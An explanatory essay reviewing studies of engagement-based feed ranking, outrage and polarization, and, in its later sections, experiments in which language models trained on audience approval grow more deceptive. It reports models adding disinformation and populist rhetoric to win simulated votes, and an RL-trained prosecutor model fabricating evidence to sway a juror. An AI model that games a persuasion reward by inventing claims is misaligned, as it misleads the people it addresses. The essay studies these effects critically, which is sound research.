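A platform that ranks posts by engagement predicts what each user will do with each post, then puts the posts it expects to draw the most activity at the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. These included whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. Twitter weighted the ten predictions and combined them into a single score.

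The choice of weights can decide which post comes first. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a share 2 points and a reply 20, and the feed has to rank a neighbor's photo of a repaired playground and a stranger's post calling the user's party a gang of traitors.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground photo | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.22 |
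| Insult | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0.65 |

The insult ranks first even though the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo. If a reply counted the same as a like, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.125 to the insult's 0.08. The insult moves ahead once a reply counts for more than 2.8 likes.

The score counts replies regardless of what they say. Replying "this is a disgusting lie" to the insult counts the same as congratulating the neighbor. The system therefore learns to expect more replies to similar insults and shows the user more of those insults.

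404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed that this happened. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the biggest reason people saw "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies were causing it. X then multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This presumably works because people pick fewer fights with their friends. In the example, the photo would now score 1.62 if the neighbor counts as a friend, well ahead of the stranger's insult. But the system still doesn't distinguish angry replies from kind ones, so the insult would score 9.05 if a friend had posted it.

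### What hostile posts earn

An engagement ranker should favor hostile posts only if they increase activity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether they do on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten readers would find it so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. This was 7% of the posts, comments and replies on the group's screens.

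An index of their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9.2% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads there, and they saw 6% fewer ads on Twitter. They made up for some of this by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. So a platform that reduces hostile content may lose some of its users' time to competitors that haven't.

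An effect of 0.054 is small, but a platform with half a million users per version would almost never miss it.

People don't necessarily enjoy what they engage with. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey experiment, and those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But the researchers found some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath. Showing this user more toxic posts would increase their engagement but leave them worse off.

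Toxic posts and threatening posts overlap only partly. Abuse of a football referee is toxic, and a sober report about missile tests isn't.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues studied which posts Twitter's ranking selected. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The extension covered the page while it worked so nobody saw the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets at random and asked the user about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the user feel and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

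The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than the newest tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46% contained hostility to the other side, compared with 38% of the political tweets among the newest. The results were much the same when the language model GPT-4 labeled the tweets instead of readers.

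After reading tweets the algorithm chose, people felt worse about their political out-group (−0.17) and slightly better about their in-group (0.08), although the in-group effect wasn't significant among left-leaning users. This is what we would expect if hostility between groups also produces some cohesion within them. But the in-group effect is small, and Milli and colleagues asked the question immediately after each tweet, so the feeling might have faded soon afterward.

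Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the chronological one (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

### Giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted rather than by engagement. They used the tweets they already had, about 20 for each user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, then kept the ten highest.

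The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. This was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Users' feelings about their in-group and out-group did not differ significantly after reading the two feeds.

This test drew on only a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Many tweets also tied because the scale had only three steps, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group hostility, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not become more one-sided.

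### Replying to what you dislike

The Twitter audit measured hostility but didn't test whether replies caused it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for that connection in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They surveyed them on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026), then compared the values expressed in two feeds, one of posts from accounts the user follows and one of posts chosen by X's algorithm.

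People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote a post if it conflicted with the user's values. Most interactions were likes and reposts, usually of posts the user agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. The posts the algorithm promoted resembled the ones people had replied to, as one would expect if it gave replies a heavy weight.

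The conflict was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers say their evidence points to a difference in behavior, since Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that X might simply contain more right-wing material. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) supports that possibility. It found that in 2023, X's algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than its chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. The algorithmic feed would therefore have shown Democrats more posts to object to, even if they never replied to any.

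The study didn't randomly assign some users to stop replying, so it can't establish that replies caused the conflict. Bier presumably knew how the system worked, so his description of the reply predictor makes the explanation more credible.

### A feed the researchers built themselves

Outside researchers can observe what X's algorithm selects, but they can't be sure what it optimizes for. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone do so. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. The second put the newest posts first,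 and the third reduced the influence of extreme users.

Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts after the election. By either figure, the effect grew when political feeling was high. This fits the idea that a ranker optimized for immediate engagement will promote alarm that starts elsewhere, though the researchers did not measure alarm itself.

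People with the engagement feed did not post, like or share differently from the others. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or moralizing posts. But a small minority can still determine what everyone sees. Suppose 3% of users reply to half of the insults they see and the other 97% never reply. The average reply rate for insults is then 1.5%, three times the rate for the playground photo. A ranker that relies on averages will show insults to everybody. One that learns each person's habits would show them mainly to the 3%, so better personalization might spare most users while showing the angriest ones more insults.

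The engagement feed led people to overestimate how much others in their network disliked the other party. It also led them to misjudge how acceptable their network found toxic posts, although Northwestern University and Kellogg Insight disagree about whether they overestimated or underestimated this. Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement feed only imitated commercial ones. But the researchers know what their feed was ranking for, while nobody outside X knows this about X's feed.

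### Is it just what people want?

People may be blaming ranking for the effects of users' own tastes. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists several common misperceptions, including that people on average see a lot of problematic content online and that algorithms are largely responsible. For example, Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, although critics had earlier said that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos.

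The Twitter audit partly answers this objection. Users had already chosen whom to follow, but the algorithm still selected angrier and more hostile tweets than the newest ones from those accounts. Its selection was also more hostile than the one users made when asked about each tweet separately. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* found a similar gap among young adults, who distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed should put first.

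Survey answers may understate how much users like hostile content, because someone who enjoys insults may not admit it to a researcher. The audit can't rule this out. But users who only wanted to look civil should also have rejected attacks on the other side, and they kept about as many of those as Twitter's algorithm did.

So demand seems to explain posts that attack people's opponents better than posts in which those opponents attack them. People choose the first kind when they can. They are less keen on the second, and engagement ranking shows them more of it than they ask for. Posts of the second kind are also the most likely to make people feel threatened. A few posts from opponents that seem to prove how awful they are may be more frightening than many posts from one's own side saying so.

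Ranking can also change what users choose to see. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led some people to follow new accounts, and those follows would look like the users' own preferences in any later study.

### What happens to the people who see it

Researchers have to change how many hostile posts people see to find out how the posts affect them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 Americans on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. Examples include calls for violence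 against the other party's supporters, or for jailing them (University of Washington, *Social media research tool can reduce polarization*, 2025).

The researchers left participants' feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In the other, it added flagged posts, and people saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party afterwards, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other, takes about three years to change by this much in the United States.

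Both results were only just statistically significant, and the true effect of seeing fewer flagged posts could be as small as 0.15 degrees. But the two experiments support each other, because changing feeds in opposite directions moved feelings in opposite directions. Most participants didn't notice any change in their feed, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger rose or fell by about 5 points while people were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

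Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones got no more than moderate political ones, which complicates the idea that hostility attracts engagement. If this holds generally, a ranker might promote hostile posts mainly because they are about politics. Changing the feeds also had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, although all the differences went in the expected direction. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, covering the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Any effect was evidently small, as it was in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues.

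Piccardi and colleagues changed the dose of hostile content themselves. They did not test what X's algorithm does to people as it stands.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues did test that. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so the study could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

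People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological one, and their views on current issues moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current events, their answers shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change.

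Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations, in the same direction as the effect of switching it on. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other part, so a full reversal would have been easy to see.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. People who got the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years has already followed these accounts, and still follows them after it is turned off.

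Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were different from everyone else. They were a little older, better educated and more interested in news, and adjusting for such differences didn't change the result. But they may also have wanted more control over what they read, or reacted more strongly to losing it, and nobody measured either of these.

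Neither switch changed affective polarization. The algorithm influenced what people thought about Ukraine and Trump's legal troubles, but it didn't make them like the other party any less.

### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content. Yet after three months their political attitudes, including affective polarization, had not changed significantly. Other experiments in the same project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

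These results are compatible with the ones from X if switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its effects. All of Meta's users had already used the algorithm before the experiment, like the people in Gauthier's study for whom switching it off had no effect. Nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on at Facebook, where few people could have avoided it beforehand.

A chronological feed also changes several things at once. Meta's version cut uncivil posts on Facebook but showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have worked against each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed one thing, cutting flagged posts by 91%, and feelings warmed by 2.1 degrees. On Twitter, going from the algorithm's political tweets to the chronological ones reduced the share with out-group hostility from 46% to 38%, or by about a sixth. At the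 same rate, a cut of that size might warm feelings by about 0.4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues designed their study to detect 2 degrees, and an effect of 0.4 would be hard to find in most studies.

That calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of posts. The other half of Piccardi's experiment doesn't fit this assumption well. There, seeing only 23% more flagged posts cooled users' feelings toward the other party by 2.5 degrees. At that rate, Gauthier's users should have cooled noticeably toward the other party when the algorithm came on, and they didn't. The posts added in Piccardi's experiment matched the user's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive than the mixture X supplies. It is also possible that one of the estimates is wrong.

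The kind of posts a study promotes seems to matter more than how long the study runs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered feeds on three platforms for up to six months and still found a reduction of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how people felt about the two parties. The posts it promoted included ones that appeal to both sides.

None of these experiments could change the platform for everybody. If Facebook switched off its algorithm for the whole country, people who write posts to rank well might start writing differently, but users in an experiment never see those changes. The measured effects could therefore be much smaller than the effect of ranking on a society, though they could also be about right.

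### Hostility is not the same as threat

Most of this evidence concerns Democrats and Republicans being rude about each other. For someone who identifies strongly with a party, the other party is an out-group and can be an external threat. But most of the posts in these studies needn't describe any danger. For example, "Republicans are idiots" is hostile but gives a Democrat no particular reason to be afraid.

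The Twitter audit's findings on emotion fit this pattern. The algorithm amplified expressions of anger about twice as strongly as expressions of anxiety, and it raised readers' own anger about twice as much as their anxiety (0.27 versus 0.12). In political tweets, anger was by far the main emotion it amplified, possibly because anger makes people reply, while worried people may just keep reading. If so, a feed that gave more weight to time spent on a post and less to replies might shift from anger toward fear. A company that made this change to get rid of ragebait could end up closer to the problem in the newsletter example.

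Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. According to the article in Stuff, it was most likely to push down posts about caring for others, including distant strangers, or about reliability or the environment. Such a feed seems well suited to stories about outside enemies. But a post thanking the fire brigade is also about keeping society safe, so the result doesn't show how many of the amplified posts described a danger.

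Gauthier's results are mixed on this point too. People given the algorithmic feed placed a higher priority on immigration and crime, which politicians often describe as threats. Yet they also became more favorable to Russia's position on a war it had started. If ranking favored foreign threats in general, they might have become less favorable. The feed seems to have passed on the concerns of the accounts it promoted, and in 2023 many of those belonged to conservative activists who worried more about immigration than about Russia. X's algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed did, so its users may have seen less reporting about real dangers.

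In *When Danger Strikes*, Choi, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) built a "threat dictionary", a list of words that tend to appear in writing about danger, to measure how threatening a text is. In more than a century of American newspapers, threat scores rose with wars, natural disasters and epidemics. Periods with more threat language also had higher approval of the sitting president, tighter social norms and more ethnocentrism, as the research on rallies and group conflict would predict. On Twitter, messages with more threat words tended to spread further.

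A ranker that counts shares will give a higher score to messages that are shared more. This is the first link in the argument, and it applies to threat language as well as insults. The evidence that threat language spreads further is correlational, though. During a hurricane, people share more and also use more words like "destroy" and "danger", so some of the spread may be due to the hurricane. A word count also can't distinguish a true warning from a false one.

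The obvious next step would be to combine this method with the Twitter audit by counting threat words in the tweets the algorithm chose and in the newest tweets from accounts the same user follows. This would show whether ranking amplifies threat language. Researchers could also give users one feed or the other, ask how likely they think they are to be burgled, and compare the answers with police figures. Brady and colleagues did something similar with partisan dislike. Their users overestimated how much their own network disliked the other party, which isn't the same as overestimating the danger from that party.

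### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Hostile posts on Facebook may have contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz measured anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook by counting posts about refugees on the page of a right-wing party, Alternative für Deutschland. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook a lot than in similar towns where they used it less.

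Towns with many Facebook users could differ from others in ways that affect the number of attacks, such as having more young men. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at Facebook and local internet outages, and found that the link between anti-refugee posts and attacks weakened or disappeared during them. The number of young men in a town would probably matter just as much while Facebook was offline, so this finding makes it much more likely that Facebook itself contributed to the violence.

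The outages do not show that ranking caused attacks on refugees. An outage removes the ranked feed but also groups, private messages and the party's page, any of which people could have used to spread rumors or organize. The study also doesn't separate true stories about refugees from exaggerated or invented ones. It does add evidence about harm to outsiders. A platform that measures engagement counts the clicks of people who read about refugees, and an attack on a refugee hostel doesn't lower that number.

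## What creators and language models learn from audience rewards

People who post to a feed ranked by engagement can see how each post did, and the likes or money they receive may change what they write next. If so, engagement ranking affects how much hostile content exists as well as how many people see it. Language models can learn from the same kind of feedback, and they write much faster than people.

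### Learning outrage from likes

The psychologist William Brady, who later ran the Bluesky experiment, looked for this kind of learning on Twitter. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) draws on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. A classifier identified tweets expressing moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish someone.

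People expressed more outrage on days after their outraged tweets drew more likes and shares. The effect was small. Twice as much feedback predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day, so someone who writes ten outraged tweets a day would write one extra about every four days. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, who may have already done most of their learning, and in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common to begin with.

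The researchers tested whether feedback causes the change by having 240 people choose which tweets to post in a simulated Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants picked either an outraged or a neutral political tweet. They learned to choose whichever kind earned more likes, even when it was the neutral one. But the instructions had told them to collect as many likes as possible, and many people on Twitter presumably have other goals.

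Outrage is also different from alarm. When Brady and colleagues repeated the Twitter analysis for negative tweets in general, which include expressions of fear and sadness, they found a smaller effect among people who had discussed Kavanaugh and none among those who had discussed the airline. Likes may therefore teach people to accuse others more readily than to warn about them. Accusations can still make an out-group look threatening. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had felt when they wrote their tweets. Readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, which inflated the readers' beliefs about hostility between groups.

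### Earning money from another country's fears

Meta pays selected Facebook creators according to the views and engagement their posts attract, whether or not the posts are hostile. Koebler (2024) reported in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-made spam, and that they had learned how to make it from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram.

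Other creators found that they could make money from fear of immigrants. *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a team of journalists, traced 128 Facebook pages and groups aimed at British audiences to a network in Sri Lanka. They had a combined 1.6 million followers and members. More than 90% of the pages and groups featured content about migration, nearly all of it hostile and much of it made with AI. Posts called migrants "invaders" and claimed that the government wanted to outlaw Christmas.

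The operator seems to have cared more about the audience's response than the message. Some of the pages occasionally posted in favor of immigration. A page that had represented a Mexican church abruptly switched to AI-made content against migrants. On the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London, the operator asked the people running his "UK pages" to report their reach. He also sold courses teaching that political topics go viral fastest. He told journalists that he targeted "old people" because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he claims to have earned $300,000, but he has a reason to exaggerate that figure because he sells courses on making money.

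A creator in Pakistan seems to have cared even less about the message. He is a devout Muslim who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today, which called for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK. The page also promoted the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), he earned about $1,500 a month from it. He said that AI tools had produced all of the page's content, including its name, and that his English was too poor to understand the videos. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues. If he was telling the truth, he resembled the program with ten newsletter templates, which keeps whatever scores well regardless of what it means.

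These pages contained all three kinds of threat content. The claim about Christmas was invented, and "invaders" exaggerated what migrants were doing. But the Sri Lankan network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed the rally in London, a real event. The most popular AI-made image showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, with a question in the caption about whether readers wanted the military to "secure the borders". It got 123,000 likes, though it made no checkable factual claim.

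Under Meta's rules, inflammatory posts about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that the company enforced this poorly. Meta deleted the Britain Today accounts after the reporters flagged them. Suppose a page earns $1,500 a month for a year before Meta deletes it, and its owner then needs three months to build another. The owner has averaged $1,200 a month over those 15 months, so an honest page would have to earn more than that to do better. Deletion works as a penalty only if it happens quickly or makes it hard to start again.

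The practice has continued on a larger scale. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes more than 500 Facebook pages and 39 websites that posed as American news outlets and made money from content against immigrants and Muslims. The pages had 2.8 million followers.

These cases show that engagement payments can lead people to invent threats to a country they don't live in, but not how often this happens, because investigators were looking for hate. ISD found the Sri Lankan network while monitoring hate speech against migrants, and a search for fake recipes might have found just as many creators posting those. It's also unclear whether false threats pay better than other content.

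### Training a model on the winning message

A training program can automate what creators do by hand when they check which posts did well. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

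In the election task, a model read a biography and wrote two versions of a speech, reasoning privately before each. The language model GPT-4o-mini then played twenty voters, each with a different persona. The sample personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each voter compared the speeches, wrote out their thoughts and picked a candidate. Training made the model more likely to produce the speech most voters preferred and the reasoning behind it, while the other speech was discarded. A second method also trained the model to predict the voters' written thoughts.

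The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source biography. But the voters saw only the speeches, so they couldn't check them against the biography. A false claim could lose votes only if it made a speech less appealing.

A more capable model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for unwanted behavior. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers in 88 of 100 sampled cases. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

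| Behavior | Model | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric, elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts, social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
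| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Nearly every rate rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell with both methods even though its posts became more popular.

### Large percentages of small numbers

The best-known figure from this study is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, so more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15, and the trained model sold almost no better than the untrained one.

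The abstract also combines results from two different models when it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric. In the detailed results for the main audience, the 12.5% rise came from a version of Qwen that won 52.4% of its contests against the untrained model, a gain of 2.4 points. The 4.9-point gain came from a version of Llama, whose populist rhetoric rose by 8.5%.

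Small changes could also be due to chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This gave them a second measurement of the untrained models, which no audience had influenced. Untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.8% the first time and 5.9% the second. Llama's apparent improvement after training, from 7.8% to 5.5%, is not much larger than the difference between these two measurements of the same model.

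Qwen's increase on social media is better supported. When Qwen learned from the audience's thoughts as well as its choices, its disinformation rate was 4.8% with both audiences, well above either untrained measurement (1.7% and 2.7%). With the simpler method, the rate rose with the first audience but fell slightly with the second. Disinformation in elections rose by a quarter with the first audience but did not change on average with the second.

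The most consistent result was an increase in populist rhetoric, which occurred in both models, with both training methods and both audiences. All four trained versions of Llama used more of it than untrained Llama had in either measurement.

### Did the false claims win the votes?

Training can make a model less accurate even when inaccuracy doesn't help it win. Qwen's most successful social media version won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained model, 7.5 points more than half, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose by 3.1 points. Even if disinformation turned an even contest into a certain win, the increase would add only half of 3.1 points, or about 1.6, to the win rate. More than three quarters of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

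Populist rhetoric could have mattered more. For Qwen, it rose by 3.3 points while the win rate rose by 2.4, so by the same reasoning it could account for up to 1.7 of the 2.4 points. This upper limit leaves out speeches that were already populist and became more so. A direct test would pair speeches that differ only in a populist phrase and see which one wins.

Real voters might also respond differently from GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou tested only sales pitches on people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared a pitch by untrained Llama with one by a trained version. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to what the simulation predicted. But each participant made about 25 choices, so the 925 choices are less informative than choices by 925 different people. The test also didn't separate honest pitches from misleading ones, so it can't show whether people preferred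 the misleading ones.

### Populist language and invented enemies

Neither of the election measures counts invented threats. GPT-4o flagged a message as "disinformation" if it contained a number or other quantitative claim missing from the source biography. It would therefore miss a speech that falsely accused an opponent of plotting to close every church, because the accusation contains no number, and it would flag a correct unemployment figure that the biography didn't mention.

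The measure can detect exaggeration. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model, either Qwen or Llama, wrote that it had killed 80. This makes a real danger look larger than the article reported, but only by two deaths, and such an error could just as easily make a danger look smaller.

The check for populist rhetoric, which is closer to the subject of outside enemies, looked for charged phrases such as "take back", "fight for the people" or "the system is broken". In one pair of speeches, the untrained model's version described the candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". The trained model's version added an attacker, with the candidate running to resist "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

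But a speech can count as populist if it promises to fight for the people without naming anyone they need protection from. An enemy in the speech may also come from the candidate's biography. If the biography already mentioned an assault by the radical left, the model had learned to emphasize an existing accusation rather than invent one. The results therefore support the claim that training on votes makes campaign language more combative, but they are weaker evidence that it makes models invent enemies.

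### Persuading real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, and compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

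One of their methods closely resembles training on an audience's response. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. For each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this moved opinions 2.3 points further on average than sending an ordinary reply. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

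Another method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. It didn't clearly increase persuasion, but it raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The method resembles El and Zou's training on winning messages but had a better effect on accuracy. This may have been because the imitated conversations came largely from bigger models, which in this study tended to be both more persuasive and more accurate.

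The largest losses of accuracy had other causes. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. The number of checkable claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25, and the model may have run out of accurate ones.

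Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about 0.9 to 6.6.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became even less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This fits the limit calculated from El and Zou's win rates. Inaccuracy looks mostly like a side effect of making so many claims.

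A side effect can still produce false threats. If a chatbot has to argue that immigration endangers the country, it will look for evidence of danger, and some of the evidence it gives will be wrong. If it were arguing for cheaper bus fares, it would presumably make mistakes about buses instead. Its assigned position may affect what its false claims are about more than the reward does.

The best strategy also depends on what is rewarded. In these conversations, facts persuaded people better than appeals to their moral values, but the pattern seems to be different for likes. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2025) analyzed about 227,000 videos and found that moral and emotional appeals went with more likes per view, while logical arguments went with fewer. Appeals to shared identity and values also went with fewer, which suggests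 that a system rewarded for likes wouldn't necessarily try to make people feel united. These are only correlations, and the study's category of emotional appeals includes empathy as well as fear.

### A prosecutor that invents evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger increase in fabrication. The researchers built a game from criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It was supposed to use only the evidence provided. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

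Some jurors initially put their chance of convicting at 10%. Before training, the two main models raised that figure by 49 and 37 points. After training, both raised it by 86 points, to 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained in, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

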